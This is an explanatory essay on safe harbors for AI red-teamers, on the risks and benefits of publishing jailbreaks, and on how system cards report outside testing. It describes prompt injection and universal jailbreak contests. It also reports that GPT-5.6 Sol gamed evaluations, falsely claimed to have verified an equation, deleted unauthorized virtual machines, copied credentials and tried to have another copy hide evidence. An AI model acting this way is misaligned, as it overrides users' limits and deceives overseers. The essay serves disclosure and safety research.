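Ben, the student with an ordinary account, has full editorial control over his findings because no company sees his draft, but he has to worry about what might happen after he publishes.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes how company rules work against testers. A company's usage policy lists what people may not ask its models to produce. Its terms of service make any breach of that policy a breach of contract, for which the company can close the account or sue. A careful safety test can therefore break the terms even if it harms nobody. If the tester then publishes the findings under their own name, the company has a record of the breach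 and of who committed it.

A researcher who loses an account may be unable to finish other work, such as a thesis that depends on the same model. AI companies also have more control over their critics than many other online businesses do. People can study much of the web without an account, but they generally need one to use a leading AI model, and they can't see its answers to other users.

Longpre and colleagues report several effects on what researchers do:

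- They share findings only with a few close contacts, or delay disclosure, especially for the most sensitive flaws.
- They choose safer topics, such as mild text prompts instead of disturbing images or attacks that involve tools.
- They wait to see what happens to the first person who tries something.
- They suspect that it helps to know someone at the company, because applications for official research access can go unanswered.

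The paper draws these observations from informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues, so they show what some researchers fear but not how common the fear is. It does cite a documented case in which a company suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

Outsiders have nevertheless published many jailbreaks, and Longpre and colleagues cite more than a dozen papers on them. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) answer in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that much of this work comes from research groups with direct connections to the companies, and that thousands of others may be unwilling to take the risk. This is plausible but hard to check, because there is no record of the tests people were afraid to run. The risk evidently deters only some people, and it probably weighs most on those who, like Ben, have no powerful institution behind them.

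### What the 2024 proposal would promise

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbor would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed the company's disclosure policy. A technical safe harbor would protect their accounts from suspension. A tester would need both, because an automated system could still ban someone the company had promised not to sue, and keeping the account would not prevent a lawsuit.

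A company can't exempt people from enforcement just because they claim to be researchers, so the paper proposes two alternatives. The company could let trusted universities or non-profits decide which accounts to protect, or it could keep its normal enforcement and give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

By June 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed the open letter supporting the idea. Klyman and colleagues wrote in a memo that some companies were sympathetic but their lawyers were cautious, and that several companies had indicated they wouldn't change their policies until the government made them. They therefore asked Congress to add protection for AI research to a pending bill on access to social media data. They also proposed extending a Pentagon bounty for AI security flaws to cover unsafe model behaviour.

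Under the proposal, researchers could still lose control over publication. If legal protection depends on following the company's disclosure policy, the company can require confidentiality in that policy, as OpenAI's bounty rules do.

### Which promises companies have made

OpenAI had a safe harbor for security research before the 2024 proposal. In its 2023 *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, the company treated research that followed the policy's rules as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law. It also promised not to bring copyright claims for bypassing technical controls, and waived any terms of service that would interfere with the research.

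OpenAI's safe harbor required researchers to follow the confidentiality rule described earlier, and it did not cover anyone who reported a flaw "under threat of full disclosure". A researcher who followed Google Project Zero's practice and told OpenAI that she would publish in 90 days whatever happened might have lost her protection by saying so.

OpenAI's safe harbor now covers model issues, while Anthropic's still excludes adversarial testing. On paper, OpenAI has therefore moved closer to the 2024 proposal than Anthropic has, but neither company has adopted it in full.

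In 2026 HackerOne tried to create a common standard, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers who face claims from third parties. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, the framework covers research on safety and unexpected behaviour in AI systems as well as conventional security flaws. The article names no AI developer that had adopted it, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment.

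The commitments that CyberScoop describes would help a tester if a company threatened to sue, but they don't clearly stop the company from closing the tester's account, which is the more likely punishment.

A company's promise also can't bind prosecutors. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the anti-hacking law. HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". A test of whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women, for example, involves no security flaw. The department's computer crime section supported an exemption from copyright law for such work. So did Klyman and colleagues, but they warned that researchers could still face liability under other statutes.

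### Cover for misuse

The main objection to a safe harbor is that criminals could use it to protect themselves. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon could register as a safety researcher, try hundreds of jailbreaks, and claim good faith when the company notices. The company may be unable to tell that person from a real researcher.

Klyman and colleagues reply that "safety testing does not entail additional safety risks", because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway and a safe harbor protects only research that follows strict rules. That claim is too strong, because a tester who gets a dangerous answer still has it, even if she meant well and followed the rules on good faith.

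A promise not to sue gives criminals very little, since a breach-of-contract suit is unlikely to deter someone planning a serious crime, and anyone who caused harm would lose the promise anyway. Protection from suspension is more dangerous because closing an account is one of the few things a company can do while misuse is under way.

An appeals process would largely solve the problem of impostors. The company could suspend a suspicious account at once and restore it when the researcher showed what she was doing, so an impostor would gain nothing while the account was suspended. Honest researchers would lose some time. Advance approval through universities would spare them the delay, but it would favor people with the right affiliations, which is one of the complaints that led to the proposal. Companies could also exclude the most dangerous subjects, such as help with biological weapons,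 from the technical protection and let only vetted testers work on them.

Under such a scheme, Ben could ask his university to vouch for him before he tested a chatbot on drug doses. Hana, a pharmacist who tests in her spare time, might have no institution to ask, so she would depend on the appeal.

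## Whether publishing a model flaw helps attackers or defenders more

The dispute over who controls a tester's findings is partly about facts. Developers expect a published flaw to help attackers most, while many researchers expect it to help the people who build and rely on AI systems. The evidence has improved a good deal since 2024, but much of it comes from prize contests to attack AI models.

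A tester can choose how much to publish about a flaw. Hana, the pharmacist in the invented example, could announce only that a chatbot's medical safeguards have a flaw. She could add its kind and severity, such as that the June version gives out overdose instructions in 30 of 100 attempts. Or she could post the exact phrasing that gets past the safeguards. The danger of publishing depends on whether other people would find the phrasing anyway, whether it works on other models, and how soon the company can fix the flaw. The benefit depends on whether defenders elsewhere would use what she published.

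### Would someone else find it anyway?

Secrecy protects users only while nobody else knows about the flaw. In conventional software, other people used to be fairly unlikely to find the same flaw soon. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri et al., 2026), a preprint on how AI has changed the search for software flaws, cites an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw during a 90-day wait is under 2%.

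AI tools have probably raised the rate at which different people find the same flaw. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" in the reports his project receives, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). He warned that anyone who finds a bug with AI should assume somebody else has found it too. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), a talk by Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used program curl, makes a similar point about people who run the same tools. Far more people are also looking for flaws. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 people or groups credited with finding flaws in the first ten months of 2026, against 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to first-time finders.

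A test by the security firm Echo points the other way. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws*, Echo had three AI models audit the same three open-source packages. Of the 121 potential flaws they flagged, 100 came from a single model and only one from all three. Each model ran just once, and the packages' maintainers had not confirmed the flaws. The two accounts are compatible, since people may keep finding the same flaws when they use the same tool but seldom when they use different ones.

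Nobody seems to have estimated a yearly rediscovery rate for jailbreaks. Contests give a rough idea, because many people attack the same model at once. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day contest that HackerOne ran with the training company Hack The Box. About 98% of the 217 active players completed the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. Anthropic reported that only four of 339 participants passed all eight levels of its Constitutional Classifiers demonstration, a public challenge held in February 2025, and one of them used a universal jailbreak.

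The strongest attacks may come from very few people. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest run by Gray Swan AI, a company that specialises in such events. The 464 participants tried to make AI agents obey instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other material the agents read, without the agents' replies showing any sign of it. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

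Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. The largest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. That group and three of the others each came from one person. This suggests that the other participants would have taken a long time to find the same attacks. However, the researchers grouped attacks by similar wording, so a second person who exploited the same weakness in different words would not have counted as a rediscovery.

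Keeping an easy jailbreak secret achieves little. If Hana's phrasing is something a worried patient might type, thousands of people could come across it. But withholding a universal jailbreak that took an expert weeks to build could give the developer useful time to fix it.

### Does it work on other models?

Jailbreaks have carried over between models for years. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes early experiments in which prompts built to break two open models also worked more than 45% of the time on Claude 1 and GPT-4, and more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5. Those models are long out of date, but jailbreaks also carried over between newer ones in the recent contests.

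Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models in the contest and on two others. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest to break, and only 44 of the attacks came from successes against it. Those 44 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model from Alibaba, never worked on Opus 4.5, though they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models.

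*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the same pattern from a larger Gray Swan contest in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Attacks that worked on robust models tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the contest.

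These figures probably overstate how well a typical jailbreak would transfer between models. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. Dziemian and colleagues also asked vendors to switch off any filters they run around their models, and tried each attack only once per model.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that a jailbreak's transfer to another model depends on how strong it is against the original model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. The first factor fits the contest results, where the attacks that beat the best-defended model transferred best.

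The most controlled study, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), used small models that its researchers could train themselves. For each of 25 mixtures of training data, they took three models whose initial training differed only in its random starting point. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

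Chang and colleagues measured how closely pairs of models agreed on which prompts worked, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement:

- 0.984 for two models from the same initial training run
- 0.811 for two runs on the same data
- 0.779 for two runs on different data

In the paper's other results, jailbreaks often carried over between models, though its title might suggest otherwise. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 93% as often on a model from another run on the same data, and about 92% as often when the data also differed. The ranking did change, and the best of 91 jailbreak templates stayed the best in only 27% of pairs from different runs. All of these models were tiny by commercial standards and shared one design, so two companies' products might well agree less on which jailbreaks work.

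Success rates from different studies aren't comparable. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that one type of attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when a simple keyword check graded the answers, and 2.7% when another AI model graded them. A published success rate means little unless the tester explains what counted as a success.

Publishing a working method is more dangerous when it transfers between models, because attackers can take a prompt that beats the best-defended model and use it against weaker ones. The developers of those weaker models also have the most to gain from seeing the prompt. Both points strengthen the case for telling every affected developer.

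### How soon can the developer fix it?

Old jailbreaks become less effective on newer models. *JailMeter* (2026) describes a test of 11 published methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models. Success rates generally fell on newer models, most clearly within one family. Larger models were sometimes an exception because they are better at following complicated instructions. Dziemian and colleagues found a similar drop in Google's models. The contest attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Neither result shows that publication caused the improvement, because the developers might have strengthened their models anyway.

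Users of the current model need protection before its successor is released. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that repeating the same safety training won't help them much, since two rounds of it left almost the same weaknesses. A developer would have to train on new examples or put a filter in front of the model.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer and assumes that it updates its safeguards every 24 hours. Someone who found a universal jailbreak might get only a few dangerous answers before the next update blocked it. If real developers worked that fast, publishing a jailbreak a week after reporting it would carry much less risk.

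There is very little evidence on how quickly developers respond to jailbreak reports. Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2024 that companies varied dramatically in how likely they were to reply at all. Piao and colleagues found that vendors' disclosure policies covered AI flaws only after researchers had published work on them and incidents had occurred, though the delay was much shorter for jailbreaks and other language model flaws. A company can change its policy without fixing anything, so this finding is only weak evidence about repairs.

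Software flaws are much better documented. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, publishes the dates of each report and its fix. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of these cases and found that the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. How a flaw is reported may also affect whether it gets fixed. By late 2026, maintainers had fixed 82 of 87 flaws reported by Google's AI bug finder, Big Sleep, but only 165 of the 3,216 that Anthropic had sent to them directly. Differences in the quality and severity of the reports may explain some of that gap. AI developers could publish the same two dates for every jailbreak report without revealing the prompts.

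This problem is hardest for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. In August 2025, OpenAI ran a public red-teaming contest for two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Weedon (2025) points out in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that a company that releases a model this way can no longer enforce safeguards or withdraw access. A jailbreak may work on a downloaded copy for as long as someone keeps that copy. Secrecy can still make the jailbreak harder to find, but it can't give the developer time to repair those copies, because no repair will reach them.

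A fix may also fail without anyone noticing. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw. For *X.js* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in JavaScript packages, researchers re-ran published proofs of concept (code that demonstrates a flaw) against the versions that were supposed to be safe, and in 94 cases the proof still worked. Some of these were probably clerical errors in the listed version numbers, but two packages, with more than 980,000 and 500,000 weekly downloads, were still vulnerable in their latest release. The researchers reported both cases privately and withheld the names until the public entries were corrected.

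Only someone with the working method can run such a check. For a hosted chatbot, that is normally the company and the tester, and the tester may be under an NDA.

### Who uses published flaws?

Publishing a model flaw helps defenders more. Chang and colleagues trained their models on Tülu 3, a public training dataset whose safety examples include jailbreaks that people had used in the wild. Some of their planned test prompts turned out to be in the dataset, so they removed those prompts. Any developer can train on the same dataset, including one too small to employ its own red team.

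*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes from Jailbreak Chat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted for the ones they liked, to simulate which jailbreaks would be in circulation each day. It tested ways to detect attacks as that mix changed. Research on draft models uses transfer as a defence, with small models checking prompts before the main model answers them.

Jailbreak Chat also shows how publication could help attackers. *JailbreaksOverTime* assumes that novices would pick the jailbreaks most popular at the time. That is plausible, but the site's votes measure popularity among its visitors, not how many of them wanted to do harm or whether any succeeded.

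In software, attackers do use published information, but how quickly they do so has changed little. Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws that the American government added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of their CVE record. The median delay between record and listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24% and 30% of each year's entries were already on the list by the day of the record, so for those flaws publication came too late to have tipped off the attackers.

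AI models have written working attacks on browsers within hours using only the public fix, which suggests the problem will get worse. Lbath and colleagues accept that attackers may not yet use AI at scale, or that the records may miss it. When a company fixes a hosted chatbot, it publishes no code for an attacker to study, so the tester's account may be an outsider's only lead. Its level of detail therefore matters more than it would for a browser.

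### What the contests released

Organisers of the public contests made similar choices about how much to publish. Anthropic announced how many people had beaten its classifiers, but not the winning prompts. Bozdemir and colleagues published solve rates and general types of tactic. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* includes success rates, common strategies and some shortened examples of successful attacks. Gray Swan selected 4,700 attacks for a benchmark. It planned to release test cases but keep the leaderboard private, partly to prevent misuse and partly to stop developers from tuning their models to known attacks.

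The 2026 contest gives the fullest account of who received what:

- The public got the testing software without the attack texts, a list of 27 strategies with their success rates, a few examples, and 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model.
- Each partner company got the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones.
- The British and American government institutes got everything.
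- Other researchers could ask Gray Swan to test a model against the full benchmark.

Dziemian and colleagues described the five most widely effective groups of attacks only in general terms, to prevent misuse.

This arrangement gives the public useful information without the most dangerous material. But the 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 went to Anthropic and the two governments, even though they also worked on every other company's models. Developers outside the partnership would presumably have to rely on the public subset, which deliberately excludes the attacks that transfer best between models.

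OpenAI said more about the aims of its gpt-oss contest than about what would happen to the findings. It offered $500,000 in prizes and listed the types of flaw it wanted, including deception and improper tool use. It argued that each new issue could become a reusable test. Weedon, writing as the contest opened, welcomed it but said outsiders couldn't tell which flaws OpenAI already knew about or whether it had addressed them. She wanted a report on which findings led to changes and which were only documented.

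There seems to be no record of harm from any of these releases. That is only mildly reassuring, because the organisers removed the strongest attacks before publishing and nobody appears to be tracking how people use the rest. Someone who used a prompt from a research paper to commit fraud would also have no reason to disclose where they got it.

### How much to publish

Contestants broke every model in both Gray Swan contests, so an attacker learns almost nothing from hearing that a particular chatbot has a flaw, but customers who hear this can take precautions. The table applies the evidence to Hana's jailbreak.

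| What Hana could publish | What attackers gain | What defenders gain | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's medical safeguards have a flaw | Very little | Customers can take care, and other developers can test their own models | Publishing soon after reporting it |
| The June version gives overdose instructions in 30 of 100 attempts | A reason to try this chatbot | A measure of the risk, and a baseline for judging the fix | Publishing after a short wait for the first repairs |
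| The exact phrasing | A tool that may work on several companies' models | A test for other models, and a way to check the fix | Telling affected developers privately, and publishing only if it no longer works on models in use |

The case for publishing the kind and severity of a flaw depends on whether "kind" means the kind of harm or the kind of trick. Hana can safely describe the kind of harm, which here is overdose instructions, but describing the kind of trick is riskier. In the 2026 contest, successes against several models rose sharply at certain points, and Dziemian and colleagues think participants may have found an effective strategy and reused it. Gray Swan still published its list of strategies, which developers can use to plan their defences, but a detailed enough description of a trick comes close to giving attackers the method.

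The 95 Qwen attacks suggest that a workable rule for publishing a method is to try the attack on the main models first and publish it only if it fails on those with the most users. The rule isn't foolproof, because a new training run can change which jailbreaks work best, and a prompt that fails on every current model might succeed on a future one. The contests also took place in simulated settings, so they don't justify publishing a prompt that extracts real instructions for a biological weapon.

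An independent laboratory could check the company's repair without making the method public. Hana could give the phrasing to the laboratory, which would run it against each new version of the chatbot and publish the success rate. If the company announced a fix and the phrasing still worked 20 times in 100, readers would find out.

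## How much of what testers find reaches system cards

OpenAI has said that it published many of its red-teaming findings in system cards and blog posts. Outsiders can't compare a card with the confidential reports behind it, but they can check whether it gives details such as who ran each test and how many flaws they found. Some evaluators also publish their own accounts of the same work. OpenAI's recent cards include findings that embarrass the company, but they seldom give the counts a reader would need to judge how much is missing.

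### Two OpenAI cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers and experts, or about 12 hours each on average. OpenAI divided the work into campaigns. In one, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement or security tried to get help with planning violent attacks. They compared unlabelled answers from GPT-5 and the older o3, and rated GPT-5's safer in 65% of the comparisons. That figure measures GPT-5's safety relative to o3, not how often it gave dangerous answers. The testers also identified possible jailbreaks, but OpenAI's passage on the campaign doesn't give the number.

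OpenAI gave numbers for a campaign on prompt injection, which means planting instructions in an email or web page for an AI agent to obey. Two outside groups reported 47 findings over two weeks, from which OpenAI lists 10 notable issues. The other findings may have been duplicates, mistakes or minor flaws. OpenAI doesn't say who decided which findings were notable. The company made some fixes before the release and planned more work on the remaining risks.

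OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 9, 2026), which covers three models, describes the safeguard testing as more intensive than for any earlier release. Starting on June 3, four private red-teaming organisations spent over a month looking for universal jailbreaks. They could read the reasoning of the AI monitor that blocks dangerous answers and see how the filters labelled each attempt, which no real attacker could do. OpenAI doesn't name the organisations or give the number or severity of the flaws they found. It says only that it mitigated all the findings before launch.

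OpenAI presumably uses "before launch" to mean before the general release in July. It gave Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations on June 26, and testing that began on June 3 and lasted over a month must have continued after that date.

The card names Britain's AI Security Institute, which had similar access, and includes its unfavorable findings. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

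The table shows what OpenAI disclosed in its passages on four tests that looked for weaknesses.

| | GPT-5: prompt injection | GPT-5: Microsoft's red team | GPT-5.6: private red teams | GPT-5.6: AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers named? | No, "two external red-teaming groups" | Yes | No, four organisations | Yes |
| Number of people | Not stated | More than 70 | Not stated | Not stated |
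| Time spent | Two weeks | Several weeks | Over a month | Several rounds |
| Flaws found | 47 | No count | No count | No count, but universal jailbreaks in every round |
| Severity | 10 notable issues | Harmful cyber answers mostly of moderate severity | Not stated | High enough for long hacking tasks |
| Fixed by release? | Partly | Not stated | All, according to OpenAI | OpenAI worked on the reported ones; the institute expects more |
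| Version tested | ChatGPT's connectors and protections; no version given | Several versions | A copy of the product, while OpenAI was changing its safeguards | The safeguards changed between rounds |
| Who wrote the passage? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI gave a count for only one of the four tests, in 2025. Without a count, "all findings" could refer to three jailbreaks or three hundred. The missing counts matter most for the private red teams, because readers have little other check on firms whose names are secret. The AI Security Institute also publishes its own reports, which gives a developer a reason not to play down the institute's results.

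OpenAI was far more specific about an attack it found itself. It used over 700,000 hours of computing time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks and tried the best one on a benchmark of hacking tasks. With the blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and never after OpenAI strengthened them. Hana, the pharmacist, would want the same before-and-after figures for her finding, but OpenAI provides none for the outside testers' jailbreaks. It also doesn't disclose how many other jailbreaks its search produced.

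Both cards are openly incomplete. OpenAI describes the safeguards section as a public summary of an internal report, which also includes details that might help attackers. That risk is a good reason to withhold prompts, but the number of jailbreaks in each severity class would help attackers little.

### METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tested Sol before the general release and published its own post. In its card, OpenAI links to the post and labels the paragraph beneath the link as OpenAI's summary, so readers know who wrote it. OpenAI doesn't do this for the other outside evaluators in the card.

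METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon. This is the length of the tasks a model can complete in half its attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task had ruled out, and the estimate varied widely depending on how METR scored those attempts.

| Subject | OpenAI's summary in the card | METR's post |
|---|---|---|
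| Time horizon | Not a robust measurement; no figures | About 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR discards those attempts, over 270 hours if cheating counts as success; none of them robust |
| How often it cheated | At an unusually high rate | More than any public model METR had tested with the same setup |
| Examples of cheating | None | Two, including the extraction of hidden code that gave the expected answer |
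| Why it cheated | Probably training for persistence and better instruction following | The model's own tendencies, and perhaps the wording of prompts and tasks |
| Incidents inside OpenAI | METR took them into account | They included attempts to have another copy of the model hide evidence of misbehaviour |
| Verdict | Sol would not enable fully automated AI research | The same, and Sol is below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement |
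| Limits of the test | The time horizon only | Testing before release can't show whether later models have learned to avoid detection |
| Version tested | Not stated | The final version, and one trained not to refuse |

OpenAI had a fair reason to leave out the three estimates, since METR doesn't trust them. Still, including them would have shown readers that the result varied more than twentyfold depending on how cheating was scored. Each estimate was also highly uncertain. METR gave a range of 5 to 40 hours for the lowest and 13 to 11,400 hours for the middle one. In the GPT-5 card a year earlier, OpenAI had printed METR's estimate of 2 hours 15 minutes along with its range.

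The GPT-5 card also included a criticism from METR. If METR had found serious risks from OpenAI's internal use or from theft of the model, the best time to act would already have passed when METR got access. Only METR's own post includes its comparable warning about Sol, that the usual tests cannot rule out that a model has learned to evade monitoring.

METR was reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because it took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would worry more about a future model that seemed to behave well. OpenAI's summary includes the cheating but not this argument about how to interpret it.

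The card does describe specific cases from OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff's use of the model. In one, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking and deleted work on them. In another, it wrote in a research draft that it had verified an equation when it knew it had not. In a third, it copied login credentials between machines without permission. OpenAI also disclosed that Sol did this kind of thing more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. METR's post, which METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish, refers to internal incidents only in general terms.

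### SecureBio's account of the same model

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, also tested Sol and published a summary and a full report. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and the card give matching scores on the tests they both cover, with Sol at about 54% on a virology test, 60% on molecular biology and 68% on a test of knowledge that only a few specialists have.

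The most striking difference is that the card omits SecureBio's results on refusals. After the limited release in June, SecureBio tested how well the safeguards distinguished dangerous biology questions from harmless ones. Sol answered 99% of the safe questions but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refused over 90%.

The result of SecureBio's check may have arrived too late for the card, which is dated July 9, because SecureBio ran the check after June 26. But OpenAI can revise a card after publication. It added a passage on automated red-teaming to this one on August 3, and in April 2026 it added a section to the GPT-5 card, eight months after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a log of later changes, including a correction to health scores after OpenAI found it had set up the test wrongly. OpenAI could add a late finding from an outside tester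 in the same way.

The card's own figures are more reassuring. Sol avoided unsafe answers to OpenAI's most severe biology prompts 94.3% of the time, which OpenAI called a slight regression from GPT-5.5. The 94.3% and SecureBio's 66% measure different things. OpenAI trains its models to give safe, general answers to some risky questions instead of refusing, so a model can fail to refuse without saying anything dangerous. The two organisations also used different questions. A reader with both numbers would at least know to ask how much of the gap these differences explain.

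Other omissions make OpenAI look worse. According to the card, a version of Sol trained not to refuse set a new record on a task about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders. SecureBio adds that the version meant for launch refused the task, which would have reassured readers. On a test of rebuilding published biological AI tools, OpenAI compared the unrestricted version's score of 85% with GPT-5.5's 82%. SecureBio's post gives 82% for the ordinary version, so customers got a model that was about as good as its predecessor at this task.

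OpenAI also kept SecureBio's most worrying general conclusion. It wrote that the model, despite weaknesses in judgment, could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. SecureBio's own summary is, if anything, milder.

Neither account fully establishes whether SecureBio tested the released model. SecureBio had several versions and reported on one "that was stated to be the representative launch candidate", so it relied on OpenAI's description. METR wrote that it had the final version.

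These comparisons suggest that OpenAI reported the evaluators' main results accurately but left out details that change how a reader would interpret them. Some of the omissions helped the company and others didn't. The comparisons are possible only because METR and SecureBio published their own findings. Readers can't tell from the card whether OpenAI was just as accurate about the four private firms or much less so.

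### Other cards and other yardsticks

System cards are long, and many readers will stop at the summary. In the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, the company judges that the model is far from replacing its research staff and adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". Readers can learn from this that the outside testers didn't contradict Anthropic, but not who they were or how close they came to contradicting it. METR was among those who assessed the model.

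Anthropic also writes in the summary that it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak". This is more informative than OpenAI's "all findings" because it names a severity class, but it would be true whether there were no jailbreaks or dozens just short of critical.

The same summary says that, in Anthropic's tests without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Most of the weaknesses reported in these summaries come from the developer's own tests, so a card can include unflattering results without containing much from outside testers.

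Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, has read many system cards closely. He called the GPT-5.6 card "a light read" and complained in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI leaves out many things that Anthropic includes. He was giving his impression of an earlier edition of the card, before the general release, and did not count the omissions.

*Audit Cards*, the review that found gaps in most evaluation reports, offers more systematic criteria based on the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access. The GPT-5.6 card does well on access. OpenAI explains what the AI Security Institute and the private firms could see, and which filters it switched off for SecureBio. It gives a line or two on some evaluators' backgrounds and doesn't disclose how much it paid anyone.

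OpenAI presents its long-standing relationships with private red teams as a strength, because the testers know the safeguards and needn't start from scratch with each launch. This is a real advantage, but the relationships can also create a conflict of interest. A firm that depends on being invited back has a reason not to complain publicly about how OpenAI describes the firm's findings. The system card doesn't name the firms, so readers can't judge how dependent they are.

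Gray Swan, which has run several public attack contests, also tests models for developers, and OpenAI names it in the GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra system cards. In December, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that compares models from different developers, saying that much of the laboratories' own evaluation data stays private. The tracker began with 17 benchmarks, 12 of which Gray Swan developed with the chipmaker Nvidia. Anyone may reuse the results with attribution.

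Gray Swan announced that, "unlike its private evaluations conducted for AI labs", it pays for these tests itself and has full editorial control. The wording implies that it lacks one or both in its private work. The announcement is partly an advertisement, and Gray Swan sells testing to the companies it ranks, though it has published a conflict-of-interest policy. Such a tracker lets readers compare models without relying on developers' system cards, but it can't show what a tester found in an unreleased version or with the safeguards switched off.

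### Old findings in new averages

Some confidential findings are later made public as part of an average. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that they no longer worked. In its September announcement, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

So readers could learn something about how easily Sol gave in to such attacks when its successor launched, two months after Sol's general release. The comparison probably makes Sol look worse than it would against typical attacks. In the Astra card, OpenAI explains that it designed a similar set of prompts to break earlier models, so it expects those models to score lower.

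If Hana's phrasing were in such a set, it would change the average by a fraction of a point. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell that a tester had found it, when they found it, or how long it worked on the public product. A refusal rate over many attacks is useful for comparing two models, but it doesn't replace a record of individual flaws.

### What bounties have disclosed

A bounty should be easy to report on, because the company must log every submission to decide whom to pay. It could publish how many submissions it received, how many were valid, how much it paid and how many flaws it had fixed, without disclosing any prompts.

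*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the publicly visible figures for OpenAI's public safety bounty while the company was also running a separate biology bounty for GPT-5.5. The safety program had rewarded six reports, and its average payment over the previous three months was $250, the lowest amount it offers. The post dates the program to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it in March 2026, so it is unclear how long the program took to reach six rewarded reports.

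The post says the most likely explanation for the low figures is that OpenAI's systems are already robust. It also suggests that too few people may know about the bounty, or that OpenAI may be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. The published numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how many reports it rejected or why. Six rewards from ten submissions would suggest that few people were looking, while six from a thousand would suggest many poor reports or very strict judging.

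The program's rules also keep some flaws out of the record before anyone decides what to publish. An attack must work at least half the time to qualify, which is far too demanding, according to the post, because a rare failure can still do a lot of damage. A flaw like Hana's, which worked in 30 of 100 attempts, would not qualify even if the program accepted jailbreaks, so it would be missing from the count of accepted reports even if OpenAI published that count honestly.

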